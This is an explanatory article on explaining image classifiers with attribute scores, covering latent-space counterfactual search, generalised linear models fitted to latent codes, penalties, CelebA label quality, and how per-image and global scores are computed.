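# Explaining an image classifier's decisions with attribute scores from generalised linear models on latent codes

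## What are attribute scores, and what are they built from?

An attribute score is a number attached to a word such as "lipstick" or "grey hair". It measures how much that property of a picture changes when a program alters the picture just enough for an image classifier to change its answer. A list of such scores is one kind of post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's decision made after the model has been trained, without rebuilding it. Attribute scores refer to named properties, whereas many other explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, which mark influential pixels and leave the viewer to guess why those pixels mattered.

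Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of faces into "young" and "not young", and it labels one photograph "young". A second program produces a slightly altered version of the same face, which the classifier labels "not young". A person comparing the two pictures by eye would probably miss some differences and have trouble saying which was the largest. Attribute scores measure the differences instead. For each feature on a fixed list, a small statistical model estimates how strongly the feature is present in each picture, and the score is the estimate for the altered picture minus the estimate for the original. If grey hair gets a large positive score, lipstick a modest negative one and eyeglasses a score near zero, then by these estimates the altered face has greyer hair, less lipstick and little or no change in eyeglasses. The scores alone don't show that the change in hair caused the change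 in label, which would take a different kind of evidence.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) sets out this method. Jeremy Goldwasser, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Giles Hooker, of the University of Pennsylvania, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 21 April 2025 and presented it as a poster on 19 July at a workshop on "actionable interpretability" at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They call the part of the method that alters pictures Counterfactual Attacks. Ways of altering pictures to change a classifier's decision already existed, but Goldwasser and Hooker say these lacked an objective measure of what had changed and a way to add up the changes over many pictures.

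### Three separate models

The recipe involves three sorts of trained model, and a reader who runs them together will misread the scores.

| Model | Input | Output | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier under study, f | an image | an answer, such as "young" | its own training data, before the explanation begins |
| Generative model: encoder E and generator G | E: an image; G: a latent code | E: a latent code; G: an image | a large collection of images |
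| Attribute model, h_a (one per attribute a) | a latent code | a prediction of attribute a | latent codes paired with human labels |

The method explains the classifier f without retraining it. The search for an altered picture follows gradients, so it needs access to f's outputs and to the direction in which a small change of input would move them. *LeapFactual* (2025), a paper on a rival method, lists the need for a differentiable loss among the limits of optimisation-based searches. The search would need some workaround for a classifier behind a web interface that returns only a label.

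The generative model represents each image as a latent code, a short vector of numbers. This model need not be related to f, and Goldwasser and Hooker cite the ability to use off-the-shelf, state-of-the-art generative models as one advantage of the method.

The attribute model for a yes-or-no attribute is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. To fit the one for lipstick, a researcher takes many images that people have labelled "lipstick" or "no lipstick", computes the latent code of each, and finds the weights that best predict the label from the code. None of this uses the answers or internal computations of the classifier under study.

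So the same attribute models can be used to explain an age classifier, a gender classifier or any other classifier of faces. The classifier f influences the scores only through the altered image, so two classifiers that led the search from the same photograph to the same altered image would get identical scores, however differently they worked inside. Any fault in an attribute model will also appear in the explanation of every classifier. For example, the lipstick model might partly pick up youth because lipstick and youth go together in its training labels.

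The classifier under study and an attribute model may both predict whether a face is young, which can be confusing. The classifier decides from pixels, while the attribute model predicts the label "Young" from a latent code, so they may disagree about the same face.

### Latent codes and where they come from

A colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of a little over three million numbers. Nearly all combinations of those numbers look like static. A generative model learns the small set of combinations that look like a particular kind of image, such as faces, and represents each one by a latent code z. The set of possible codes is the latent space. Codes that lie close together generally produce similar pictures, so moving through the space in small steps changes a face gradually. Three families of generative model matter for attribute scores, and they differ mainly in how the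 code for a real photograph is obtained.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a generator together. The encoder compresses an image into a small cloud of likely codes, and the generator rebuilds the image from a point in that cloud. Training pushes the model to rebuild images accurately and to keep the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, which leaves few empty gaps in the latent space. Goldwasser and Hooker used a VAE for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that VAEs tend to blur photographs.

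A generative adversarial network (GAN) gives sharper pictures. It trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. Nothing in this training runs from image to code. The model can produce endless faces whose codes are known, but a photograph from outside has no code until someone finds one. Finding it is called GAN inversion, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, a survey of the subject, write the problem as

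z* = argmin over z of ℓ(G(z), x)

where x is the photograph and ℓ measures how far the generated picture G(z) is from it. One can train a separate encoder network to guess z* in a single pass. One can also start from some code and improve it step by step, for each photograph anew. The trained encoder is fast but sometimes loses details, including the identity of the person. Step-by-step optimisation reproduces the picture better, at a much higher cost in computation, and its result depends heavily on the starting point. Hybrid methods let an encoder supply the first guess and then refine it. *GAN Inversion* found that no method had both speed and fidelity, and *Image Inversion* (2025), a later survey that takes in diffusion models too, still describes a balance between fidelity, ease of editing and computing time.

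Inversion errors affect the scores. If a photograph's code fails to capture a small earring, an attribute model that takes only the code as input cannot detect it, even if the earring affects the classifier's decision.

The diffusion autoencoder is the most recent of the three. An ordinary diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. The noise is a kind of latent variable, but Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Diffusion Autoencoders* that it lacks semantic meaning. They added a trained encoder that produces a code in two parts. One part holds the high-level content of the image and the other holds the leftover random detail, and together they allow near-exact reconstruction. *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that changing the random detail while keeping the content fixed alters the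 picture only slightly. The content part is therefore the natural input for an attribute model.

For faces, Goldwasser and Hooker used a GAN called StyleGAN3. Like other StyleGANs, it has several latent spaces. Random codes start in a space called Z, and a small network maps each one to an intermediate code of 512 numbers, in a space that most authors call W. Each layer of the generator then converts the intermediate code into settings for its own channels, the separate feature maps that the layer computes. Goldwasser and Hooker call the 512-number space "StyleSpace". Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, had already given that name to the space of all the per-layer channel settings, which has 9,088 dimensions in a StyleGAN2 that produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They kept W for the 512 numbers, as did *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face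 Editing* (2019), the main forerunner of the recipe's linear models. W is the clearer name for what the 2025 paper calls "StyleSpace".

Inverting a photograph into W gives a less faithful copy than inverting it into W+, an enlarged version with a separate 512-number code for each layer, but codes in W are easier to edit sensibly. W also has less entanglement than Z, so changing a code to alter one attribute is less likely to alter another. The difference between Z and W may be smaller for gradient searches. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025), a study of synthetic eye images, compared the two and found no significant difference in picture quality, though the search in W reached its target faster.

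### Why the search for an altered image happens in latent space

The altered picture in the opening example is a counterfactual image, x': a version of x to which the classifier gives a different answer. People usually ask three things of it. Oueslati and colleagues list them as validity (the answer really does change), proximity (the picture changes as little as possible) and plausibility (the result still looks like a real image). The first two translate directly into a formula. For a desired answer y', one looks for the x' that minimises

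D(x', x) + λ · ℓ(f(x'), y')

where D is a distance between pictures, ℓ is now the gap between the classifier's output and y', and λ sets how much weight the second term gets against the first.

This works tolerably well for tables of data, such as a loan application, but it goes wrong for images, because there is an easy way to make the sum small. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack on image classifiers, moves every pixel value up or down by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction helps to change the answer. Each shift is too small to see, but there are millions of them, and together they can have a large effect on the output. The result is an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different answer from the classifier. It is valid and extremely close to the original, but it is useless as an explanation because a person can't see any change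 to describe.

The same minimisation can produce a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example, and which one results depends largely on how D measures the size of a change. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who put counterfactual explanations into this form in 2017, called adversarial examples "counterfactuals by another name", as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) recall in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*.

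Searching in latent space is a way round this. The program starts from the code of the original photograph and changes the code instead of the pixels. The simplest version repeats one step,

z ← z − η ∇_z ℓ(f(G(z)), y')

in which η is the step size and ∇_z the gradient with respect to the code. At each step the generator draws the picture for the current code, the classifier judges it, and the code moves a little in the direction that favours the answer y'. When the answer flips, the current picture is x'. No distance term appears, and closeness to the original comes only from starting there and stopping early. Since every candidate is something the generator can draw, a faint pattern scattered over three million pixel values is mostly out of reach, and the search has to work through the kinds of change that the 512 numbers control. Zaher and colleagues credit this update to work by Dombrowski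 and colleagues in 2024, and Counterfactual Attacks belongs to the same family. Goldwasser and Hooker describe it as resembling an adversarial attack on the representation of the image, along a low-dimensional surface.

Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *LeapFactual* claims that generative models keep counterfactuals within the range of realistic data and so avoid adversarial artefacts. Zaher and colleagues argue that plain gradient steps treat the latent space as flat even though the generator bends it, so the search can drift into codes that give implausible pictures. They also cite several studies in which researchers used generative models to make adversarial examples that look perfectly realistic. Those examples seem to rule out guaranteed protection, but they do not show how often an ordinary search on faces goes wrong. Attribute scores carry a further risk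 because an attribute model uses only the code, so in principle its prediction can change even where a viewer would see no difference in the picture.

Some other ways of making x' take a lot of computation. DiME, a method built on diffusion models, needs around 1,800 steps per counterfactual by Oueslati and colleagues' count. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) also searches the latent spaces of large pretrained generative models, with no task-specific training. Goldwasser and Hooker note that the scores can be computed for counterfactuals from any method, but that their own method lets one do so with little computation. A latent search already produces the codes of both pictures, so there is no need to encode the counterfactual first, as there is with a method that outputs only pixels.

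### CelebA, the source of the labels

Attribute models need labelled images, and for faces these usually come from CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. According to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the official page of the Hong Kong group MMLAB, it contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The photographs come from the internet, and MMLAB makes the dataset available for non-commercial research only. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, some for facts such as eyeglasses or a hat and others for judgements such as "Attractive", "Big Nose" and "Young". Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method on classifiers of age, attractiveness and gender, all of which have counterparts among the 40 labels.

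A professional labelling company assigned the labels, but *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* does not explain how. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed on eyeglasses 3 times, on lipstick 133 times, on "Young" 169 times and on high cheekbones 512 times, about as often as if they had guessed the last at random. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement. Even for those 12, the labels that come with CelebA contain many errors, and the error rate can differ greatly between positive and negative labels. About 43% of a sample labelled bald were not bald, while 0.4% of those labelled not bald were bald. Cropping may cause some of these problems, since a necklace visible in the full photograph can lie outside the cropped face.

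The labels are also correlated with one another, as Park and He (2026) measured over the whole dataset in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. The strongest positive correlation was between "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick", at 0.80. "Wearing Lipstick" correlated at −0.79 with "Male", a label that records how a person looked to an annotator, not how they identify. "Young" fell into the same cluster as the cosmetic attributes. A regression fitted to the lipstick label can therefore predict that label well by picking up makeup in general, or a feminine appearance, with little information about the lips.

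## How is a model that predicts an attribute from a latent code fitted?

The altered picture in a counterfactual explanation is always new, so an attribute model must predict well on pictures it wasn't fitted to. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that only neural networks can do this reliably from pixels, and that training one for each attribute may take a lot of computation. They therefore fit a generalised linear model to the latent codes for each attribute, which takes little computation and, because the codes are so short, may need far fewer labelled images.

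A generalised linear model starts with a weighted sum of its inputs. For a latent code z with d entries, the sum is

u = c + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

where the weights β₁ to β_d make up the coefficient vector and c is a constant called the intercept. In the 512-number space W, the model for one attribute therefore has 513 numbers to estimate. A link function connects u to the scale of the label, so that a probability stays between 0 and 1 and an expected count stays above 0. The last ingredient is an assumed probability distribution, which describes how labels scatter around the prediction and so fixes how heavily each error counts during fitting. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the guide to these methods in a free Python library, presents the link and the distribution as the two extensions that turn ordinary linear regression into the generalised kind.

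For example, if a lipstick model has β = (2, −1) and c = −0.5, and a face has the latent code z = (1.0, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The meaning of this value depends on the type of regression.

### Three kinds of label

Lipstick is a yes-or-no attribute, which calls for logistic regression. The model converts u into a probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

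and for u = 1.0 this gives 0.731. Read in the other direction, u is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and this function is the link. To choose β and c, a program looks for the values under which the actual labels would have been most probable. With y = 1 for "lipstick" and y = 0 for "no lipstick", it maximises the log-likelihood

ln L = Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

over all the training images i. If the face in the example does wear lipstick, it contributes ln 0.731 = −0.31 to the sum. If it doesn't, it contributes ln 0.269 = −1.31, so a confident wrong prediction costs more than a hesitant one.

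No formula gives the best coefficients directly, so the program improves them in steps. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β is Σ (y_i − p_i) z_i, the sum of each image's error times its code. A face with lipstick and a prediction of 0.731 has an error of 0.269, and it adds 0.269 and 0.134 to the slopes for the two coefficients, which favours raising both. The fit is complete when the contributions from all the faces sum to zero. The log-likelihood is concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

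A coefficient in a logistic model describes a change in odds. Adding 1 to z₁ with z₂ fixed adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of lipstick by e² ≈ 7.4. The change in probability depends on the starting point. In the example, a step of 0.1 in z₁ raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.769, but if u were 4, the same step would raise it only from 0.982 to 0.985.

Logistic regression fails when the attribute does not rise or fall steadily along one direction in latent space. If one direction runs from short hair to long hair, a logistic model can describe "long hair" well, but not "medium-length hair", which is most likely in the middle. Goldwasser and Hooker suspect that youth and attractiveness are non-linear in W, and that this may be why logistic models of those two labels did worse than neural networks working from pixels. Attributes with more than two levels, such as hair colour,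 need either a multinomial logistic model with one coefficient vector per level or several yes-or-no models.

For an attribute measured on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a head, the usual choice is linear regression. The prediction is u itself, and the assumed distribution is the normal, or bell-shaped, one. Up to a constant the log-likelihood is then

ln L = −(1 / 2s²) Σ (y_i − u_i)²

where s² is the variance of the labels around the predictions. Maximising it comes to the same thing as minimising the squared errors, and a program can find the solution directly. Each coefficient gives the change in the attribute, in the attribute's own units, for one more unit of a latent entry. Nothing keeps the predictions within a sensible range, however. Let the attribute be the share of the forehead that hair covers, from 0 to 1. The face in the example gets a prediction of 1.0, or complete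 cover, and moving z₁ from 1.0 to 1.25 gives an impossible 1.5.

Counts, such as the number of lesions in a medical image, call for Poisson regression. The expected count is μ = e^u, the link is the logarithm, and the assumed probability of seeing exactly y lesions is μ^y e^(−μ) / y!. The log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ [y_i u_i − e^(u_i) − ln(y_i!)]

With u = 1.0 the model predicts 2.72 lesions. The same move of z₁ to 1.25 raises u to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.48. In this model, each rise of 0.5 in u multiplies the expected count by 1.65, so the first rise adds 1.76 lesions and the next, to u = 2.0, adds 2.91. A code far from the training data can therefore get an absurd prediction, since u = 5 gives a prediction of 148 lesions.

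A Poisson distribution also has a variance equal to its mean. At a mean of 2.72, the chance of no lesions is only about 7%, and a count of 20 is practically impossible. Lesion counts could well vary more than that, with none in most patients and dozens in a few. The predicted averages may still be reasonable, but the model understates its uncertainty and gives too much weight to images with high expected counts. Negative binomial regression has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. *Penalized negative binomial models for modeling an overdispersed count outcome* develops a version for data with many inputs. According to its review of earlier methods, researchers had mostly used only the Poisson distribution for such data.

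| | Logistic | Linear | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | yes or no | number on a continuous scale | count |
| Assumed distribution | Bernoulli (a single yes-or-no outcome) | normal | Poisson |
| Prediction | 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) | u | e^u |
| Prediction when u = 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | 2.72 |
| Adding 1 to entry z_j | multiplies the odds by e^(β_j) | adds β_j | multiplies the expected count by e^(β_j) |

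### Penalties on the coefficients

Goldwasser and Hooker had 10,000 latent codes for each fit, or about 19 for every number to be estimated. That may be too few when the attribute is rare. If 2% of the faces are bald, a model with 512 coefficients has only 200 bald examples, and it can easily fit coincidences among them, such as a common background colour. When some latent entries nearly duplicate others, small random errors in the labels can also change the coefficients a great deal, a problem described in scikit-learn's documentation for ordinary linear regression.

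The standard remedy is to charge the model for large coefficients. Instead of maximising the likelihood alone, the program minimises

−(1/n) ln L + κ · P(β)

where n is the number of images, P is the penalty and κ sets its strength. (Most textbooks write λ for κ.) The usual penalties are

Ridge, or L2: P = ½ Σ β_j²

Lasso, or L1: P = Σ |β_j|

Elastic net: P = ρ Σ |β_j| + ½(1 − ρ) Σ β_j²

with ρ between 0 and 1. For β = (2, −1), the Ridge penalty is 2.5, the Lasso penalty is 3, and an elastic net with ρ = 0.5 gives 2.75. The intercept normally stays out of the penalty.

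Ridge shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them exactly zero, because its pull on a coefficient weakens as the coefficient gets smaller. Lasso's pull is equally strong at every size, so it can reduce a coefficient to zero and drop that input from the model. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) compared the penalties on measurements of 3,571 genes in 72 leukaemia samples. Lasso could give non-zero coefficients to at most 72 genes, while Ridge gave them to all 3,571.

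The two penalties also treat correlated inputs differently: Ridge spreads the weight equally over identical inputs, whereas Lasso tends to keep one of a group of very similar inputs and ignore the rest. The elastic net is a compromise that keeps some sparsity without choosing arbitrarily among similar inputs. *Regularization Paths* provided fast programs for linear and logistic models, and *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models* later extended them to the whole family, including Poisson models. In an early application to images, *Using Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery to Quantify the Impact* (2017) predicted neighbourhood crime rates by fitting an elastic net to features that a neural network had extracted from satellite images.

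How much a penalty helps depends on the number of inputs. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) fitted Poisson models to the activity of 166 nerve cells in the visual cortex of two monkeys. The inputs were the internal features of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and the best layer supplied 256 maps of 10 by 10 values, or 25,600 inputs per cell. Without a penalty, the models explained 33% of the explainable variation. With a combination of three penalties, for sparsity, smoothness and the use of few maps, they explained 52%. Dropping any one of the three lowered that figure by at most three percentage points, so having some penalty mattered much more than the exact mixture. A model with 512 inputs and 10,000 images has less room to overfit, so a penalty probably helps it less, except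 for rare attributes.

Shrinkage makes the model's predictions less confident. Halving every number in the lipstick model gives β = (1, −0.5) and c = −0.25. The weighted sum u falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the predicted probability falls from 0.731 to 0.622. The model still predicts "lipstick" for exactly the same codes, because halving u cannot change its sign. Differences between its predictions for two pictures also generally become smaller, which will matter for the scores.

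A real Ridge fit would shrink the coefficient vector most along directions in which the training codes vary little, rather than halving everything, so the vector would change in direction as well as length. The intercept is not penalised, so the fit sets it so that the average predicted probability equals the share of training images with the attribute. If only the coefficients were halved and the intercept stayed at −0.5, the prediction would be 0.562.

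### When the classes separate perfectly

Logistic regression needs a penalty for another reason. If a flat boundary in latent space separates every bald face in the training set from every other face, the β and c that define it give u the correct sign for every face. Doubling β and c then makes every prediction more confident while keeping it correct, so the likelihood rises. Each further doubling raises it again, so no best fit exists. In the running example, two doublings would take u from 1.0 to 2.0 and then 4.0, and the probability from 0.731 to 0.881 and then 0.982.

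Friedman and colleagues note that, without a penalty, the coefficients diverge to plus or minus infinity when there are more inputs than images. With 512 inputs and at most 513 images, a flat boundary can separate any set of labels, even random ones, unless the points are specially arranged. Such accidental separation is much less likely with ten thousand images, but the risk is higher for a rare attribute with few positive examples than for a common one. An unpenalised program run on separable data stops when it reaches its step limit or tolerance, so the length of the coefficient vector depends on the stopping rule.

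With any of the penalties, the best fit has finite coefficients even when the classes are separable, because as the coefficients grow, the gain in likelihood shrinks towards zero while the penalty keeps rising. The size of the coefficients depends on κ, and with separable classes the predicted probabilities do too. A prediction of 0.95 for such an attribute therefore partly reflects the chosen penalty.

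### Choosing the strength of the penalty

If κ is too small, the model fits chance patterns in the training set, and if it is too large, the model predicts nearly the same thing for every picture. Cross-validation finds a value in between. In tenfold cross-validation, a researcher divides the labelled codes into ten parts, fits the model to nine of them with a given κ, and measures how well it predicts the tenth. Each part serves as the test once, and the average result is the score for that κ. The researcher repeats this for a range of values, then fits the final model to all the data with the κ that scored best. *A simulation-based comparison of Boruta, LASSO, and Elastic Net for variable selection* used this method to choose its penalties. Friedman and colleagues suggest trying 100 values, from the smallest κ that forces every coefficient to zero down to a thousandth of that, with a constant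 ratio between neighbouring values.

CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, so a random split would put pictures of the same person in both the data used for fitting and the data used for testing. A model could then do well by recognising people, which would make too weak a penalty look sufficient. Keeping all of a person's photographs on the same side of the split avoids this.

Even a careful split into training and held-out photographs will not reveal that a lipstick model mostly detects makeup, because the two labels also tend to occur together in the held-out photographs.

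The penalty also depends on the units of the inputs. If one latent entry ranges over hundredths and another over tens, the first needs a much larger coefficient to have the same effect, so it is penalised much more. The scikit-learn documentation recommends rescaling all inputs to the same spread before fitting a penalised model.

### What sparsity means in a latent space

A Lasso model is sparse over the latent entries, which have no names. The model for lipstick, for example, might use 40 of the 512 entries, with the other 472 coefficients set to zero. This sparsity does not shorten the list of attributes in the explanation, because each attribute has a separate model that still returns a prediction. The charts of Goldwasser and Hooker are short because they show only the five highest scores, out of 26 attributes in the case of the global scores.

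Whether even the 40 entries mean anything depends on the axes of the latent space. Rotating the axes of the two-number example until the first one points along β leaves each face in the same position but changes the numbers in its code. The coefficients that give the same predictions change from (2, −1) to (2.24, 0). Their sum of squares stays at 5. The Ridge penalty is likewise unchanged for every other model, so a Ridge fit makes identical predictions however the latent space is rotated. But the sum of absolute values falls from 3 to 2.24, which reduces the Lasso penalty, and a new Lasso fit will generally make different predictions.

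Zeros from Lasso are informative only if the individual axes of the space already correspond to something. They did in the monkey study, where each input came from one filter at one place in the image. The penalties concentrated the weights in a small patch of the image, which let Cadena and colleagues tell roughly which part of the image each nerve cell responded to. For the average cell, 20 of the 256 feature maps held 82% of the total squared weight. The channel settings in *StyleSpace Analysis* are also natural candidates for meaningful axes. In the Z space of a GAN, the random codes come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so there is no reason in advance to prefer one set of axes to another. Ridge is the safer choice where nobody has shown that the axes are meaningful.

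Rescaling every latent entry to the same spread interferes with this property of Ridge, because the rescaling depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the codes before rescaling them will give a different fit from rescaling them without rotation. A researcher who wants results that don't depend on the axes has to leave the entries on their original scales or multiply them all by one common factor.

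### What researchers have fitted

Goldwasser and Hooker name logistic, linear and Poisson regression as the standard choices for their attribute models, with optional Ridge and Lasso penalties. Their experiments used only logistic regression with a Ridge penalty, because every label in CelebA is yes or no. They combined some labels before fitting. For example, "facial hair" is made from sideburns, goatee, five-o'clock shadow, moustache and the reverse of "no beard". They then ran scikit-learn's logistic regression with its default settings.

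Scikit-learn's reference page for *LogisticRegression* gives the default as an L2 penalty with C = 1. C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, and for 10,000 images C = 1 corresponds to κ = 1/10,000 in the formula above. The default program does not rescale the inputs. It also does no cross-validation, which the library provides in a separate version, so every attribute got the same κ, whether common or rare. This may well be harmless for common attributes with 10,000 examples, but the paper does not compare other penalties or test the Poisson and Lasso options, so it does not show how much the scores depend on these choices.

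*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) used Lasso to predict all 40 CelebA labels from the latent codes of several kinds of generative model. The penalty was 0.005 for two types of autoencoder, 0.02 for a diffusion model and 0.1 for a normalising flow, a type of generator built from reversible steps. The paper does not explain these values. The diffusion model and the flow both had codes of 12,288 numbers, so length alone can't explain the fivefold difference between their penalties. A penalty of 0.1 may be more severe for codes with small entries than for codes with large ones, so part of any difference in accuracy between the latent spaces could come from the penalties.

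Scikit-learn's Lasso program minimises squared errors, so these fits are linear regressions on yes-or-no labels, and their raw outputs can fall below 0 or above 1. That need not make the yes-or-no answers less accurate, as the scikit-learn documentation notes for the similar case of Ridge. But an attribute score needs a meaningful scale, which a logistic model is better suited to provide.

Badrinath and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of images with and without each attribute. This prevents a model from scoring well by always predicting that a rare attribute is absent, but a logistic model's probabilities would then assume that half of all images have the attribute. Suppose the 0.731 in the running example came from a balanced training set, and the attribute occurs in 2% of ordinary photographs. Correcting the intercept for the true share subtracts ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89 from u,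 which lowers the probability to 0.053 and leaves the coefficients unchanged.

Published examples of Poisson regression on the latent codes of an image generator are hard to find, if there are any. The closest studies use image embeddings, which are short vectors from networks trained to recognise or predict things. One is the monkey study. In another, *A representation-learning approach for insurance pricing with images* (2023), street-view pictures of houses in Québec City were summarised in 8, 16 or 32 numbers and used in Poisson models of insurance claims, alongside conventional inputs such as the age of the building. When the networks had been adapted to property data, the image numbers improved predictions of sewer-backup claims on held-out data in all 12 combinations of network and vector length, but worsened predictions of hail claims in all 12. Overfitting is one possible explanation,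 because hail was by far the rarest type of claim, but the look of a house may also have little to do with hail claims.

In the same study, building age was a clear predictor of water-damage claims (p = 0.006) until the image numbers were added to the model, after which its p-value lay between 0.28 and 0.94. A coefficient describes what an input adds to the other inputs in the model, so it can shrink when they carry the same information. The 512 entries of a latent code may overlap in this way, so their individual coefficients need to be interpreted with care.

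The insurance networks and VGG-19 had no generator to turn a changed vector back into a picture. It is still unknown whether the logarithm of a lesion count varies linearly across the latent space of a medical image generator, as a Poisson attribute model would require.

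## How do the fitted models yield scores for a classifier's decision?

The fitted models need a second picture to compare with the photograph, and Goldwasser and Hooker find it by searching latent space.

### The search for the altered picture

Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier under study gives to the answer "young". Counterfactual Attacks then works as follows.

1. Encode the photograph: z = E(x).
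2. Generate the picture for the current code and run the classifier on it, which gives f(G(z)). If this has reached the target value, go to step 5.
3. Compute the gradient ∇f(G(z)), which lists how fast the classifier's output would rise for a small increase in each entry of the code.
4. Replace z with z + η∇f(G(z)) to raise the output, or with z − η∇f(G(z)) to lower it, and go back to step 2.
5. Keep the final code z' and decode it: x' = G(z').

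For a classifier with many classes, such as one for handwritten digits, f can be the output for the desired class. Goldwasser and Hooker set the targets at 0.25 and 0.75, so the search goes some way past the point where the predicted class changes.

The lipstick model from the previous section had β = (2, −1) and c = −0.5, and the face had the code (1.0, 0.5). Suppose the classifier gives this face a 0.70 probability of being young, the gradient is (0.3, 0) throughout the search, and η is 0.5. Each step then subtracts 0.15 from the first entry and lowers the classifier's output by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. After ten steps the code is (−0.5, 0.5) and the output is 0.25, so the search stops.

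The search starts from the reconstruction G(E(x)) rather than the photograph x, and the reconstruction may have lost details that matter to the classifier. If f is 0.55 for the photograph and 0.45 for the reconstruction, the classifier's decision has already flipped before the first step. Comparing f(x) with f(G(E(x))) is therefore worth doing before trusting any scores.

Before the 2025 paper, *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) also followed gradients through a latent space until the label switched, but it added a term that penalised distance from the original image.

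### The score for one image

Write g_a(x) = h_a(E(x)) for the prediction of attribute a after encoding image x. The attribute score is

φ_a(x, x') = (g_a(x') − g_a(x)) / R_a

where R_a is the attribute's range, its largest value minus its smallest. A yes-or-no attribute has a range of 1, so its score is simply a change in probability. The search above moved the lipstick model's weighted sum u from 1.0 to −2.0 and its prediction from 0.731 to 0.119, so lipstick gets a score of −0.612. The table compares this with three variations.

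| Case | Weighted sum u | Prediction | Range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, original model | 1.0 → −2.0 | 0.731 → 0.119 | 1 | −0.612 |
| Lipstick, all coefficients and the intercept halved | 0.5 → −1.0 | 0.622 → 0.269 | 1 | −0.354 |
| Lipstick, a face that starts at u = 6 | 6.0 → 3.0 | 0.998 → 0.953 | 1 | −0.045 |
| Number of lesions (Poisson) | 1.0 → 1.5 | 2.72 → 4.48 | 8 | 0.22 |

Halving all the model's coefficients reduces the score by more than 40%, even though the model's yes-or-no predictions and the two pictures stay the same. A stronger penalty can therefore make an attribute look less important even if the classifier hasn't changed. Comparisons between attributes are also less reliable if the penalty has shrunk some models' coefficients more than others.

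In the third case the weighted sum u falls by 3, as before, but the logistic curve is almost flat at such high values. The model is nearly certain of lipstick in both pictures, so the score is close to zero. The curve is just as flat near zero probability. If a model gives a face a 2% chance of being bald, raising u by 1 produces a score of only 0.033, while the same rise from a 50% chance produces 0.231. A chart of the highest scores will therefore tend to favour common attributes over rare ones. One could report the change in u instead, which is −3 in both the first and third cases, but that number has no upper limit and still depends on the penalty.

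For counts and measurements, dividing by the range puts different units on a common scale. The lesion example assumes that counts in the labelled data run from 0 to 8. A single patient with 80 lesions would raise the range to 80 and cut the score to 0.022, so the range between, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles may be more stable. A linear model has a constant slope, so its score, β_a·(z' − z)/R_a, is the same for a given move wherever it starts.

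If an attribute has more than two levels and they have an order, such as no, mild and severe scarring, one can code them 0, 1 and 2, predict the number and divide it by the range of 2. That treats the two gaps as equal, which may be wrong. Hair colours have no order, so each gets its own score. Suppose a multinomial model gives probabilities of 0.60 for black, 0.30 for brown, 0.06 for blond and 0.04 for grey, and the counterfactual changes them to 0.35, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.34. The scores are −0.25, −0.05, 0 and 0.30. They sum to zero because the probabilities must sum to one, so one colour's score can fall merely because another's has risen. Separate yes-or-no models for each colour avoid that constraint, but their probabilities may not sum to one.

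### Scores over many images

A single face may be unusual. To describe the classifier in general, one computes counterfactuals for n images and combines their scores. The simpler global score adds up sizes:

ψ_a = Σ |φ_a(x_i, x_i')|

The other keeps track of direction:

ψ_a (signed) = Σ s_i φ_a(x_i, x_i')

Here s_i is +1 if the search raised the classifier's output for image i and −1 if the search lowered it. Dividing either sum by n gives an average and leaves the ranking of attributes unchanged. Goldwasser and Hooker describe the average form on their poster.

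Suppose three faces change class. The first goes from "young" to "not young" with a lipstick score of −0.612, the second goes from "not young" to "young" with a score of 0.40, and the third goes from "young" to "not young" with a score of 0.10. The raw scores add up to −0.112, which makes lipstick seem hardly to matter. Reversing the sign of the scores for the two faces that become "not young" gives 0.612 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.912. On the whole, then, lipstick increases when the search makes a face "young" and decreases when it makes one "not young". The sum of absolute values is 1.112.

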